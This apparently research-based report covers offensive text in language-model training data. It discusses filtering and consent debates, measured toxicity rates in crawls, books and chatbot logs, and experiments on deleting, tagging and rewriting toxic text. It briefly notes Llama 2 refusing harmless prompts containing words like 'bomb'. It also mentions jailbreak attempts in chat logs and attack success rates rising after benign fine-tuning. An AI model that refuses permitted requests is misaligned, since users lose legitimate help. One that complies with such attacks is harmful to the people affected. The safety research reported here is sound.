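Both arguments so far assume that developers can decide what counts as offensive. In the best-known challenge to this assumption, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) dispute the idea that a large enough crawl represents everybody. A viewpoint passes through several stages before a model can learn from it, and they argue that each stage favours people whose views already dominate.

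For their writing to end up in training data, people first need internet access, which is more common among the young and in rich countries. They also need to be active on the sites that developers draw on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors put the share of women and girls at 8.8–15%. Harassment drives some people away from the big sites, and moderation can make this worse. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left up the accounts that sent the threats. People who feel unwelcome may set up their own sites, but a crawler that follows links can easily miss these. Their example is blogs where older people discuss age discrimination, which few other pages link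 to.

The word list used to filter C4 includes "twink", a slang term for a slim young gay man, so it removes pages that gay people wrote for one another along with the pornography. A list of slurs also removes text by writers who have reclaimed a slur for their own group, which leaves the model with less text that describes the group favourably. The paper accepts that GPT-3's quality filter removed a lot of gibberish but objects that nobody measured what else it removed.

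Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that an unfiltered corpus would also be unfair because, in their view, white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in crawled English text than in the population. They infer this from who posts online and who leaves, and do not directly compare how common the views are in each. They propose choosing what goes into a corpus instead of collecting everything and filtering it afterwards. Developers would seek out communities that the web underrepresents, budget for documentation from the start, and collect only as much text as they can document.

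Applied strictly, that last rule would forbid most current corpora. Programs can now label web pages by subject and format, which makes some kinds of documentation easy. But nobody can tell from a label such as "personal blog" who the blogger is or what they would want done with their writing.

A corpus also preserves the attitudes of the time when it was written. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote more about police shootings, including ones from years before, and a model trained earlier would not reflect that change. Bender, Gebru and colleagues feared that retraining was too expensive for models to keep up with such shifts. This is less of a concern now that large companies replace their models every few months, although the new models still learn from a lot of old text.

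A deeper objection is that no neutral definition of offensive text exists. Men and women, for example, differ in what they regard as sexual harassment online, so any automatic rule will conflict with some people's judgment. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) takes up this argument. "Epistemic injustice" is a philosopher's term for wronging people as sources of knowledge, and the paper applies it to filters that remove some groups' experiences more readily than others'. Its labellers had to weigh the harm that might come from keeping a sentence against the harm that might come from removing it, which is a better question than whether the sentence is toxic.

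Parts of this argument are now fairly conventional. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that harmfulness depends on context and that moderation carries cultural biases, though it still considers filtering promising. Letting affected groups share in the decision is a larger step, and it raises the problem of who would speak for them. Gay readers, for example, would disagree about whether to keep a page full of reclaimed slurs. Among the projects described so far, BLOOM probably came closest to sharing the decision, because its organisers had language researchers suggest websites. Even in Stranisci and colleagues' audit, the labellers were two linguistics students on an internship, not representatives of the groups whose text was affected.

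### Ask people first

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, is mainly concerned with whether a company may use someone's data at all. In October 2026 the European Union's governments approved a draft change to data protection law that would make it much easier to train AI on personal data without consent. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement issued two days later, quotes Schrems calling it "digital expropriation".

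The argument is that control over personal data is a fundamental right, which a company's wish for profit should not normally override, and that people gave their data for other purposes. Someone who chatted with friends on a social network fifteen years ago may have expected their data to be used for advertising, but could hardly have agreed to its use in training a language model. Many of the people concerned have never been customers of the company that wants their data, and a right to object is of little use to those who don't know the company has it.

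Supporters of cleaning rely on the premise that later training doesn't erase what a model has learned, and the same premise supports the argument for opt-in. If developers can't reliably remove what a model has learned, an objection made after training can only keep the data out of the next model, so permission would have to come before training to have its full effect. This is probably the best technical reason for preferring opt-in to opt-out, though noyb does not mention it in its statement.

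noyb also expects the change to favour the wrong companies. The firms that gain most from unrestricted use are the ones that already hold the most data, and these are mostly American. This is a claim about competition, and someone could reject it and still believe that companies must ask.

The view is more demanding the more it covers. noyb is concerned with personal data, so it would not object to the use of an anonymous recipe. If every use required every writer's agreement, training on web crawls would have to stop, because nobody could contact the writers of billions of pages. Even a strict opt-in rule leaves out people described in someone else's message, such as the warehouse manager.

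### Use it by default and let people object

In an overview of its privacy practices, OpenAI (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which it can use conversations for training unless users opt out. Before using them, the company separates the conversations from users' accounts and filters out identifying details. It also masks personal information in its training data with a tool that, by its account, can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. OpenAI presents opting out as a form of user control and says that feedback from users whose settings allow it helps improve the models.

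The draft European law would give this approach a legal basis. According to noyb, which opposes the draft, companies could assume that they have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI. European law lets companies use data without consent when such an interest outweighs the person's rights. People would keep a right to object in specific cases, which a supporter of the draft would presumably emphasise more.

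Supporters of using conversations by default argue that the benefit is large and widely shared, that the harm to each person is small once the company has removed their identity, and that anyone who disagrees can refuse. Under an opt-in rule, they argue, companies would lose the conversations of many people who have no objection but would never get round to changing the setting. But if people tend to leave settings alone, a company can't infer much from the fact that they haven't objected.

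Users' conversations most clearly help make a chatbot more useful, because they show what people want from it and where it fails to help. OpenAI's overview doesn't argue that they also make models safer, but *Llama 2* contains evidence that could support that argument. The paper describes safety as a problem of rare and very specific cases. Its chat model sometimes struggled with harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb", and the developers tested for this with 210 prompts written to look dangerous, including one for a sweet called Christmas Crack. Millions of users would produce a far greater variety of such cases than a small team could invent, and would also try abuses that the team hadn't thought of.

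It is less clear whether developers need users' conversations for this. Meta trained Llama 2 without its users' data, as *Dolma* notes, and paid people to write difficult prompts instead. OpenAI says it increasingly trains on text that its own models generate. Jiang and colleagues doubt that generated text can fully replace people's writing, because a model can't supply information missing from its training and its output tends to be less varied. If they are right, private conversations will become more valuable as public text runs out.

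### Which views fit together

The four documents containing a slur at the start of this report show how these positions combine. A developer who wants to clean first would delete or rewrite the abusive comment and try to keep the novel and the court judgment. One who prefers to keep and correct would train on all four. One who wants to share the decision would ask the people the slur targets, who might well want to keep the judgment even if a filter would remove it. Permission to use the warehouse worker's message is a separate matter, which depends on whether the worker agreed or had a fair chance to refuse.

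A view about offensive text can go with either view about permission. A developer could remove abusive text and also ask users before training on their conversations. OpenAI excludes websites known for harmful material but trains by default on the conversations of users who haven't opted out. Llama 2's developers kept toxic text but excluded Meta's user data. Excluding user data would only partly satisfy noyb, because the public web pages in such a corpus also contain personal data.

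Keeping offensive text is compatible with concern for the groups whose writing filters remove, and *Llama 2* gives reasons from both views. But an unfiltered corpus also keeps the abuse aimed at those groups. Asking people before using their data and giving them a part in the decision both give them more say, but the two could conflict in practice. If people who have been harassed are less willing to hand over their conversations, a corpus of volunteers' data will contain even less of their writing.

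Jiang and colleagues treat privacy mainly as a property of the text, and consider text fit for training once rewriting has removed the private facts. This may seem to avoid the question of permission, but someone who thinks users must agree first could object that the company had no right to take the text and rewrite it without asking.

Where the views do conflict, much depends on questions that evidence could answer:

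| Views in conflict | Factual questions |
|---|---|
| Clean first / keep and correct | Which approach produces less abuse after post-training, and after people try to undo it? Can a model that has read little abuse still recognise it? |
| Clean first / share the decision | Do filters remove harmless text by or about some groups more often than similar text about others? Would members of those groups remove the same text? |
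| Rewrite private text / ask first | Can anyone still identify people from the rewritten text, or from what the model learned from it? |
| Share the decision / use by default | Whose conversations does the default collect, and do some groups find it harder to object? |
| Ask first / use by default | Do people know about the default, and does an objection take effect before training? How much worse would models be if they learned only from volunteers? |

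Even with these answers, people could still disagree about whether companies should ask users first. Suppose a study found that training on users' conversations makes models much safer, and that nearly all users would agree to share theirs if asked. A supporter of using conversations by default would conclude that asking is a formality, while someone who thinks people have a right to decide would reply that the company therefore has little to lose by asking.

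## How much offensive text each kind of source contains

Published estimates of how much offensive text a source contains range from 0.01% to about 40%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between sources, but much of it comes from differences in method. A rate means little unless the reader knows which detector produced it, what score counted as offensive, and whether it is a share of pages, messages or words.

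### Crawled pages

Luccioni and Viviano made an early estimate for the unfiltered web. They sampled 1% of the files in Common Crawl's archive from late 2020, kept 5.8 million pages after filtering by language, and ran three hate speech detectors on them. HateSonar, a simple classifier trained on forum posts and tweets, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media, flagged 5.24%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38%, counting only pages with at least three matches. Requiring only one match would have raised that figure to 17.78%, and requiring ten would have lowered it to 1.16%. The similarity of the three results therefore depends partly on that threshold, and each detector also found clear hate speech that the others missed.

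The other early estimate, from *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), covers pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper compared OpenAI's training corpus for GPT-2 with an open imitation of it, each about eight million documents. In OpenAI's corpus, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective, compared with 2.1% in the imitation, even though OpenAI had blocked links from offensive Reddit communities. The block was evidently incomplete, because GPT-2 learned from at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a community that Reddit restricted, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which it banned.

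Those two rates are less certain than they seem. If Perspective already ignored everything after the first 501 characters when the rates were measured, they cover only the openings of documents. Jigsaw later retrained Perspective, which lowered the scores of many sentence openings taken from the imitation corpus. Both studies also describe the web before 2021, and Longpre and colleagues compared crawls from 2013 to 2022 and found slightly lower toxicity scores in the later ones.

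More recently, Mendu and colleagues measured three corpora using their distinction between toxic pages, which promote a harm, and topical pages, which discuss one. They had GPT-4o follow detailed instructions to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a cleaned crawl from 2024. The table gives the share of pages in each group. A page can belong to more than one category of harm, and the table omits some categories.

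| Corpus | Toxic, all categories | Toxic: sexual | Toxic: hate and violence | Toxic: self-inflicted harm | Topical, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

C4 and FineWeb are both cleaned versions of Common Crawl, so the table gives a rough idea of what cleaning does. Cleaning removes most of the pornography but doesn't reduce the share of hateful pages. FineWeb has a larger share of pages that promote self-harm, extreme dieting and the like than the unfiltered crawl does. One reason is that quality filters also discard many harmless shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else.

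Luccioni and Viviano had found much the same thing with different tools. They used a language model trained on Wikipedia to sort their pages into thirds by how predictable the text was, a common test of quality. Pages with at least three sexual terms made up 3.11% of the worst third and 0.42% of the best. The gap was much smaller for hate speech. HateSonar flagged 5.09% of the worst third and 3.47% of the best, while DELIMIT flagged slightly more of the best third than of the worst. Two studies with different detectors and filters agree, so ordinary cleaning probably works much better against pornography than against hate speech.

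Cleaning also raises the share of topical pages, because it favours news, health and law. A detector that can't distinguish discussion from promotion would flag both topical and toxic pages, which together make up about 7.5% of Common Crawl, 8.9% of C4 and 14.5% of FineWeb. By that measure FineWeb would look almost twice as bad as the unfiltered web, although GPT-4o found slightly fewer toxic pages in it.

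On the 491 pages that specialists had labelled, GPT-4o caught 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. For hate and violence, it caught only 61%, and only 73% of its flags were correct, so the gap between 0.2% and 0.3% in the table is too small to trust. Perspective did worse overall, catching 51% of the toxic pages at a threshold of 0.4, probably because it was trained to recognise rude comments and many of these pages contained false medical claims or guides to fraud.

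Some material is a serious problem even when it makes up a tiny share of a corpus. LAION-5B is a public collection of links to about 5.8 billion captioned images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed more than a thousand of them. That is fewer than one entry in a million, which would be negligible for insults, but possessing even one such image is a crime in most countries. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and the main method compared images with ones investigators already knew. LAION, the nonprofit behind the collection, withdrew it and in 2024 released a version without the known links.

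### Books and other selected works

Among selected sources, encyclopedias have the least offensive text and books have the most. Longpre and colleagues measured the parts of the Pile, a dataset of web pages, books, research papers, legal texts and other sources. They scored toxicity, profanity and sexual content with Perspective, and quality with a separate classifier. Wikipedia had about half the average profanity. Books had the most toxic, profane and sexually explicit text of any part, but also the second-highest quality score, after Wikipedia.

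The two results for books are compatible because the quality classifier measures how similar a text is to Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites. A novel with well-formed sentences will score well even if its characters swear and have sex. The high score is also partly circular, since the classifier uses books as examples of good text.

The Pile's books came from a general literature collection, pre-1919 classics, and a set of works that had not been published commercially. The last group had probably never been checked by an editor or a publisher's lawyer. Gehman and colleagues also found high toxicity in the English books OpenAI used to train the first GPT model in 2018. The Pile's classics contain the prejudices of their time, which a detector built on modern comments may well miss.

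Document length probably explains some of the result. Books are the longest documents in the Pile, and the Pile's high-toxicity documents are on average 3.5 times as long as a typical one. A long novel's score may overstate how much of its text is offensive. A collection of law books or cookbooks would presumably have scored very differently from a collection of fiction.

Longpre and colleagues also ran the same detectors over all of the Pile and C4, which allows a direct comparison between a collection of chosen sources and a cleaned web crawl. Their copy of C4 omitted the original's word-list filter.

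| Rule for counting text as offensive | Share of the Pile | Share of C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Above 0.9 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Above 0.7 | 9.2% | 14.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Above 0.3 | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| Contains a word on the C4 blocklist | 29.3% | 21.4% |

At high thresholds the Pile looks clearly better, with less than half as much text above 0.95 as C4. The advantage shrinks as the threshold falls and is gone at 0.3. The word list flags more of the Pile than of C4, because the Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long and include medical papers and court opinions that use listed words for good reasons. The high-threshold results are the better guide to serious abuse, and they give some support to the view that choosing sources helps. But the Pile's makers also left out some sources because they were too toxic or explicit, and about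 a quarter of the Pile is Common Crawl text, so the comparison is not a pure test of choosing sources.

These percentages are probably shares of the text rather than of the documents. The word list removed 21.4% of C4 in this comparison, close to the 21% of tokens that Dodge and colleagues found and well above their figure of under 8% of documents.

There are now four quite different estimates for C4 alone:

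- 0.01% of documents, according to a word list similar to the one that had already filtered the corpus
- 2.1% of pages, according to GPT-4o
- 5.75% of documents, according to a classifier that needed only one bad sentence
- 24.2% of the text, according to Perspective at a threshold of 0.5

None of these figures is necessarily a mistake, but someone quoting only one of them could support almost any position on filtering. Results can differ even with the same detector and threshold. Using Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, Gehman's team found toxicity in 2–4% of web documents, while Longpre's team found it in 24% of web text. The corpora differed, but the gap seems too large for that alone to explain. Counting text instead of documents gives more weight to long documents, and the two teams may also have handled long documents differently before scoring them.

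### Conversations with chatbots

The public evidence on user inputs comes mostly from free services that researchers set up to collect conversations. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations from a website where people could talk to 25 models without registering. They ran OpenAI's moderation service on every message, and it flagged at least one message from the user or the model in 54,427 conversations. They counted these conversations as unsafe, and 62% of them involved sexual content.

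Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TOXICCHAT*, relied on human judgement instead. Researchers labelled 10,166 opening messages from the early weeks of the same website's chatbot, except those with very low Perspective scores, which they treated as harmless. Judging by a small trial, this shortcut missed about one in 48 toxic messages.

WildChat came from a similar service, in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) gave people free access to OpenAI's models without an account if they agreed to share their conversations. Ai2 later released a much larger successor, WildChat-4.8M. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), the public version has 3.20 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones.

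Two further collections, *ShareChat* (2025) and *sharetrawl* (2026), consist of conversations that users published through the "share" links of commercial chatbots. *sharetrawl* extends *ShareChat* to 244,484 conversations with ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and six other services, and keeps the toxic material.

| Collection | Reported by | Detector and threshold | Unit | Offensive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
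| ToxicChat | Lin and colleagues | Human labels | Opening messages | 7.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zheng and colleagues | OpenAI, its own cut-off | Conversations | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | *ShareChat* | OpenAI, its own cut-off | User messages | 3.08% |
| WildChat | *ShareChat* | OpenAI, its own cut-off | User messages | 6.05% |
| WildChat-4.8M | *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* | Probably OpenAI and Detoxify, as for WildChat | Conversations | 32% |
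| ShareChat | *ShareChat* | OpenAI, its own cut-off | User messages | 2.9% |
| ShareTrawl | *sharetrawl* | Detoxify, 0.5 | Messages from either side | 1.69% |
| ShareTrawl | *sharetrawl* | OpenAI, its own cut-off | Messages from either side | 2.79% |
| ShareTrawl | *sharetrawl* | Llama Guard 3 1B, 0.9 | Messages from either side | 4.80% |

The 32% is more likely due to a small number of people, or their scripts, sending an enormous number of messages than to people starting to behave much worse towards chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the collection period, so it ignored everything from September 2024 onwards. Another team took about a million English conversations, already deduplicated, and removed 76% of them by dropping those with frequently repeated openings. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) excluded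 every conversation naming any of four characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club* because one user was so prolific.

All three teams worked with the conversations left after toxic ones were removed, so their findings don't prove that the removed conversations were equally repetitive. But the findings make it unwise to treat 32% as representative of ordinary users. The removal was also incomplete, since the team that built the user simulator still had to filter out toxic strings.

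A developer who trains on whole conversations takes in offensive text from earlier models as well as from users. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's detector flagged 4.12% of the models' replies and 3.08% of the users' messages. In WildChat, users' messages were flagged slightly more often than models' replies.

### Why the rates don't give a ranking

Detectors can give very different results for the same text. On the same two million ShareTrawl messages, Llama Guard flagged nearly three times as many as Detoxify did. OpenAI's detector had covered only 57% of all the messages, mostly from certain platforms, so its rate is less comparable. In Lin and colleagues' test, people labelled 7.1% of the messages toxic. OpenAI's detector caught 11.7% of those toxic messages, and Perspective caught 2.7% at a threshold of 0.7. With false alarms included, OpenAI's detector would have flagged about 1% of the whole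 sample and Perspective about 0.2%.

Perspective was trained on comments, in which people mostly state their views. People talking to a chatbot ask questions and give instructions instead, and Perspective may miss a polite request for a racist joke because the wording isn't rude. Both detectors also tended to miss attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and these attempts made up 1.75% of the messages. OpenAI has since replaced the detector it offered in 2023, so the newer collections may be less affected. Still, a low rate of offensive user inputs could easily mean that the detector failed to recognize the kinds of offensive messages people send to chatbots.

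Some detectors measure different kinds of offence. A language model also rated whole ShareTrawl conversations for harm and flagged 6.15% of them, close to the 5.4% for LMSYS-Chat-1M. The two rates are similar by coincidence, since 84% of the flagged ShareTrawl conversations involved misinformation and only 13% involved sexual content.

False alarms are a further difficulty when offensive text is rare. With *p* for the true share of offensive text, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, as before, a detector flags a share

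*q* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so the true share is *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

Suppose a detector catches 80% of offensive text and flags 4% of a corpus. If it never flags harmless text, the true share of offensive text is 5%. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless text, the true share is 2.6%, and if it wrongly flags 4%, there may be no offensive text. Most of the rates in this section are between 2% and 7%, so an unknown false-alarm rate of one or two percentage points is enough to change their order. The false-alarm rate probably also differs between sources, because medical pages, novels and chat messages confuse detectors in different ways.

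The rates can also depend on who uses these services. Ai2 warns that WildChat attracted mainly developers and others in the IT sector, and that its anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site requiring registration. People who publish conversations through share links tend to pick the funny, impressive or outrageous ones. Even on a single website, the rate can depend heavily on which users choose which model. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's detector flagged at least one user message in 2.3% of conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and in 22.8% of those with Vicuna-33B, an open model. Zheng and colleagues note that they did not exclude duplicate or similar prompts from these counts, so a few people sending similar prompts repeatedly could account for some of the difference.

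Many of the flagged requests may also be tests. The LMSYS website invited people to compare models, and one obvious way to do that is to see which will write something it shouldn't. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions and found that adversarial and explicit requests come near the beginning. Requests made to test models are not a good guide to what people type when they want help with a task.

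Whether the user was testing makes little difference when training a model, because an abusive message contains the same words either way, but it matters a great deal to a company trying to predict what its own users' conversations contain. For that purpose, the public collections probably overstate the amount of deliberately explicit material, though the weaker detectors tend to undercount it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that traffic from the large commercial chatbots would be more representative, but they had no access to it.

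Comparing conversations with web pages is even harder. A user's message in LMSYS-Chat-1M averages about 70 tokens, while a document in C4 is several times as long, so finding that 3% of messages are offensive isn't equivalent to finding that 3% of pages are. None of these studies ran the same detector, at the same threshold, over crawled pages, books and private conversations. The evidence doesn't show whether user inputs in general are more offensive than the open web, though it is reasonable to guess that sexual content is more common in requests to an anonymous chatbot than in an encyclopedia.

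### Does curation mean less offensive text?

Curation often doesn't reduce offensive text, because the effect depends on which sources people choose and what rules they write. Choosing Wikipedia helps, but choosing novels raises the measured rate. Filtering a web crawl for quality removes a lot of pornography, but hateful text stays at about the same share of the corpus, and serious writing about harmful subjects becomes a larger share. The word "curated" in a model's documentation is therefore weak evidence about offensive text unless the developer also explains what they chose and removed.

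A better measurement would start with random passages of equal length, perhaps 200 words each, from books, reference works, raw and cleaned web crawls, forums and chatbot conversations. Equal lengths would stop a novel from looking worse than a tweet just because it is longer. For conversations, researchers would need to sample users first and then messages, so that a user who automated their messages counted only once. They would also need to report users' words separately from the model's. People would then label the passages, using one set of definitions that separates promoting a harm from discussing or quoting it.

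The main obstacle is the amount of labelling. To be reasonably sure of distinguishing a source that is 0.2% hateful from one that is 0.3% hateful, researchers would need about 40,000 labelled passages from each. Detectors could reduce the work if people concentrated on high-scoring passages and checked only a random sample of the rest. Lin and colleagues avoided about 60% of their labelling by skipping low-scoring messages. ShareTrawl's makers similarly had the stronger of their two models recheck 2,000 conversations that the weaker one had classified as harmless, and it flagged one. That shows only that the two models agree, so a person would still have to check such passages from each kind of source. This would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for every source, which the formula above could use to turn the flagged shares into estimates that are fair to compare.

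Outside researchers could make this measurement now for everything except private conversations. A chatbot company would have to measure those itself, but it could publish the rates of offensive text and the detector's error rates without releasing anyone's messages.

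## Whether filtered training text produces less offensive models

Deleting offensive text from the training data makes a base model less likely to produce such text but doesn't prevent it, and usually slightly weakens the model's other abilities. In experiments comparing the methods, tagging or rewriting the text generally worked better than deleting it, and the benefit lasted better after further training on an unrelated task. All this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones most people now use.

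### Deleting toxic text

In 2023, Longpre and colleagues ran the largest public experiment of its kind at the time. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and changed one thing about the training text each time. To test toxicity filters, they scored the documents in C4 and the Pile with Perspective and deleted those above a threshold, which ranged from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3. They also tested filtering with C4's original word list, and trained one model on C4 without its *least* toxic documents.

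To measure toxic generation, they gave each model the opening of a sentence, had it write 25 continuations, and counted how often at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They combined this with a test that used prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure toxicity identification, they trained each model further on labelled examples and tested how well it told hateful or biased text from harmless text. The table gives their results for C4, with changes relative to the unfiltered corpus.

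| Text deleted from C4 | Share deleted | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation | Toxic generation, all tests | Toxicity identification | Question answering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents | 7.8% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7 |
| Nothing | 0% | 41.8% | – | – | – |
| Scores above 0.95 | 2.3% | 41.9% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 5.1% | 40.3% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7 |
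| Above 0.7 | 14.2% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 24.2% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 39.2% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7 |
| Documents with a listed word | 21.4% | 31.8% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

Deleting the most toxic 2% of the text made no measurable difference to the model's output. The strictest filter roughly halved toxic output, but it deleted 39% of the corpus. On the Pile, the same threshold deleted about as much text and cut toxic output by only 31%.

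The unfiltered model's 41.8% is high partly because each opening had 25 continuations, and one offensive continuation was enough to count. If every continuation were equally likely to be offensive, the chance for each would be about 2% for the unfiltered model and just under 1% for the most heavily filtered one.

Filtering with Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 cut toxic generation almost as much as the word list did, while deleting 14% of C4 instead of 21%. But the comparison favours Perspective, because Perspective was also used to score the output. Hostile text that it fails to detect would have stayed in the training data and then gone unnoticed in what the models wrote. The true reduction in offensive output may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

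Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 have nearly the same averages but differ by almost two points on one of the identification tests, so any single loss of 1% or 2% in identification is doubtful. But the losses grow steadily as the filter gets stricter, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

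The study advised developers to favour identification during pretraining and leave the suppression of toxic output to post-training. That was a reasonable reading of the results, but the study did not test it, because none of its models went through the kind of post-training that chatbots now receive.

### What deletion costs

When Longpre and colleagues deleted the 24% of C4 that scored above 0.5, average question-answering performance fell by 2.0 points. (The version that Longpre and colleagues published in 2024 has 2.7 in the main text and 2.1 in an appendix. Since 2.7 is the result for the 0.3 threshold, it is probably a copying error.)

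It isn't clear why performance fell. A toxicity filter changes the content of the corpus and shrinks it, and either change could hurt. All the models trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens if every training sequence was full, so the models with less text trained on fewer different documents and repeated more of them.

Other runs in the same study suggest that corpus size isn't the whole explanation. Deleting 27% of C4 with a quality filter raised question-answering performance by 1.2 points, and deleting 54% still raised it by 0.7. Even deleting the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7. So the choice of which text to delete matters a great deal. But the study included no model trained on a corpus with the same amount of text deleted at random, which is needed to separate the effect of that choice from the effect of corpus size.

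*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a similar control on a much smaller scale. BabyLMs are small models that learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. About 3.4% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences significantly reduced the model's social biases and slightly harmed its performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much but harmed performance by a similar amount, so the performance loss seems to have come from removing sentences of any kind.

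The study also used a larger model to rewrite the toxic sentences. This slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewrites added the larger model's own biases to the corpus. Bias differs from abuse, so the result is only a rough guide to how much toxic text a model generates.

Both studies could be right if offensive text is about as useful as other readable text for learning general skills. Deleting a few per cent of the training text should then do little harm to those skills if the developer has plenty of other text, and more harm if the developer is running out. Mohri and colleagues studied the second situation by shrinking an unfiltered crawl and its filtered versions in proportion, then training models on them with increasing amounts of computing power.

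### A quality filter that raised toxicity

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on C4 after deleting the text that scored worst on the quality classifier described earlier. These models were better at answering questions and somewhat better at identifying toxic text, but toxic generation rose by 7–11%, depending on the threshold. Oddly, deleting the highest-quality text instead also raised toxic generation by about 10%.

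Books may be part of the explanation, since they score high for both quality and toxicity. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6%, whereas leaving out Wikipedia raised it by 4%. But this doesn't explain why opposite filters had the same effect, and they concluded only that a single quality score can't account for it.

Some of the rise may be noise. On the test with prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.4% of the unfiltered model's responses were toxic in this comparison, but the figure for unfiltered C4 was 3.9% in the toxicity-filter comparison. Using the higher baseline would reduce the largest rise from 11% to about 6%. Even so, a developer who filters hard for quality has no reason to expect a less toxic model, which fits the earlier finding that ordinary cleaning barely changes the share of hateful text in a crawl.

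### Tagging text instead of deleting it

A model can learn from offensive text without imitating it by default if its training data show which text is offensive. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. The researchers used the classifier Detoxify to score every sentence, then put one marker before acceptable sentences and another before toxic ones. The model learned to predict the markers along with the words. To get acceptable text from the finished model, the researchers gave it the acceptable marker first.

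Each model wrote 4,096 passages without a prompt. Their average Detoxify score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with markers, a reduction of more than 90%. Deleting toxic documents was also effective, but it made the model worse at predicting the last word of a passage, while training with markers made it slightly better. Another method, which penalised the model for predicting the words in toxic sentences, reduced toxicity a lot but left the model very bad at predicting last words.

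Korbak and colleagues also had a larger language model write prompts meant to provoke abuse, building on its most successful prompts over ten rounds. Even after the tenth round, the tagged model's responses were much less toxic than the ordinary model's, by up to a factor of ten. But their toxicity rose over the ten rounds and showed no sign of levelling off.

Adding the markers late was less effective. Models that had ordinary training first and markers only in a later stage remained more toxic than the model that had markers throughout. The same pattern held for leaks of personal information, such as names and addresses. The score, where lower means fewer leaks, was 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 when they were added halfway through, and 0.0023 when they were added for the last tenth of the original training text.

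Detoxify both tagged the training text and scored the output, so these results are circular in the same way as those from Longpre and colleagues' experiment. Tagging also has a weakness in open-weight models, because the model can still write toxic text and anyone with a copy can prompt it with the marker for toxic text.

### Rewriting text and teaching refusals

Maini and colleagues combined tagging with rewriting in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Their method has five steps:

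1. Two classifiers give each page a harm score from 0 to 5, and the higher score counts. One is a general language model following written instructions, and the other is a small classifier trained on examples that GPT-4 had scored. Taking the higher score misses less harmful text but raises more false alarms.
2. A language model rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explain the harm. It uses 12 formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures, and tries to make every sentence safe to read by itself. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
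3. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 become refusal conversations, in which the assistant also explains why it refuses and sometimes suggests an alternative.
4. The language model turns those conversations into articles about the ethical point, so that the lesson doesn't appear only in dialogue.
5. A program inserts a warning marker at about 5% of the positions in unsafe passages and never in safe ones. When the finished model writes, a second program repeatedly compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

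The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Before post-training, the rate was 44% for a model trained on ordinary web text and 11% for one trained with these measures. After all the models went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusals, they looked about equally safe.

The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, which contain nothing harmful.

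| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after the maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethical articles added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers added | about 8% |

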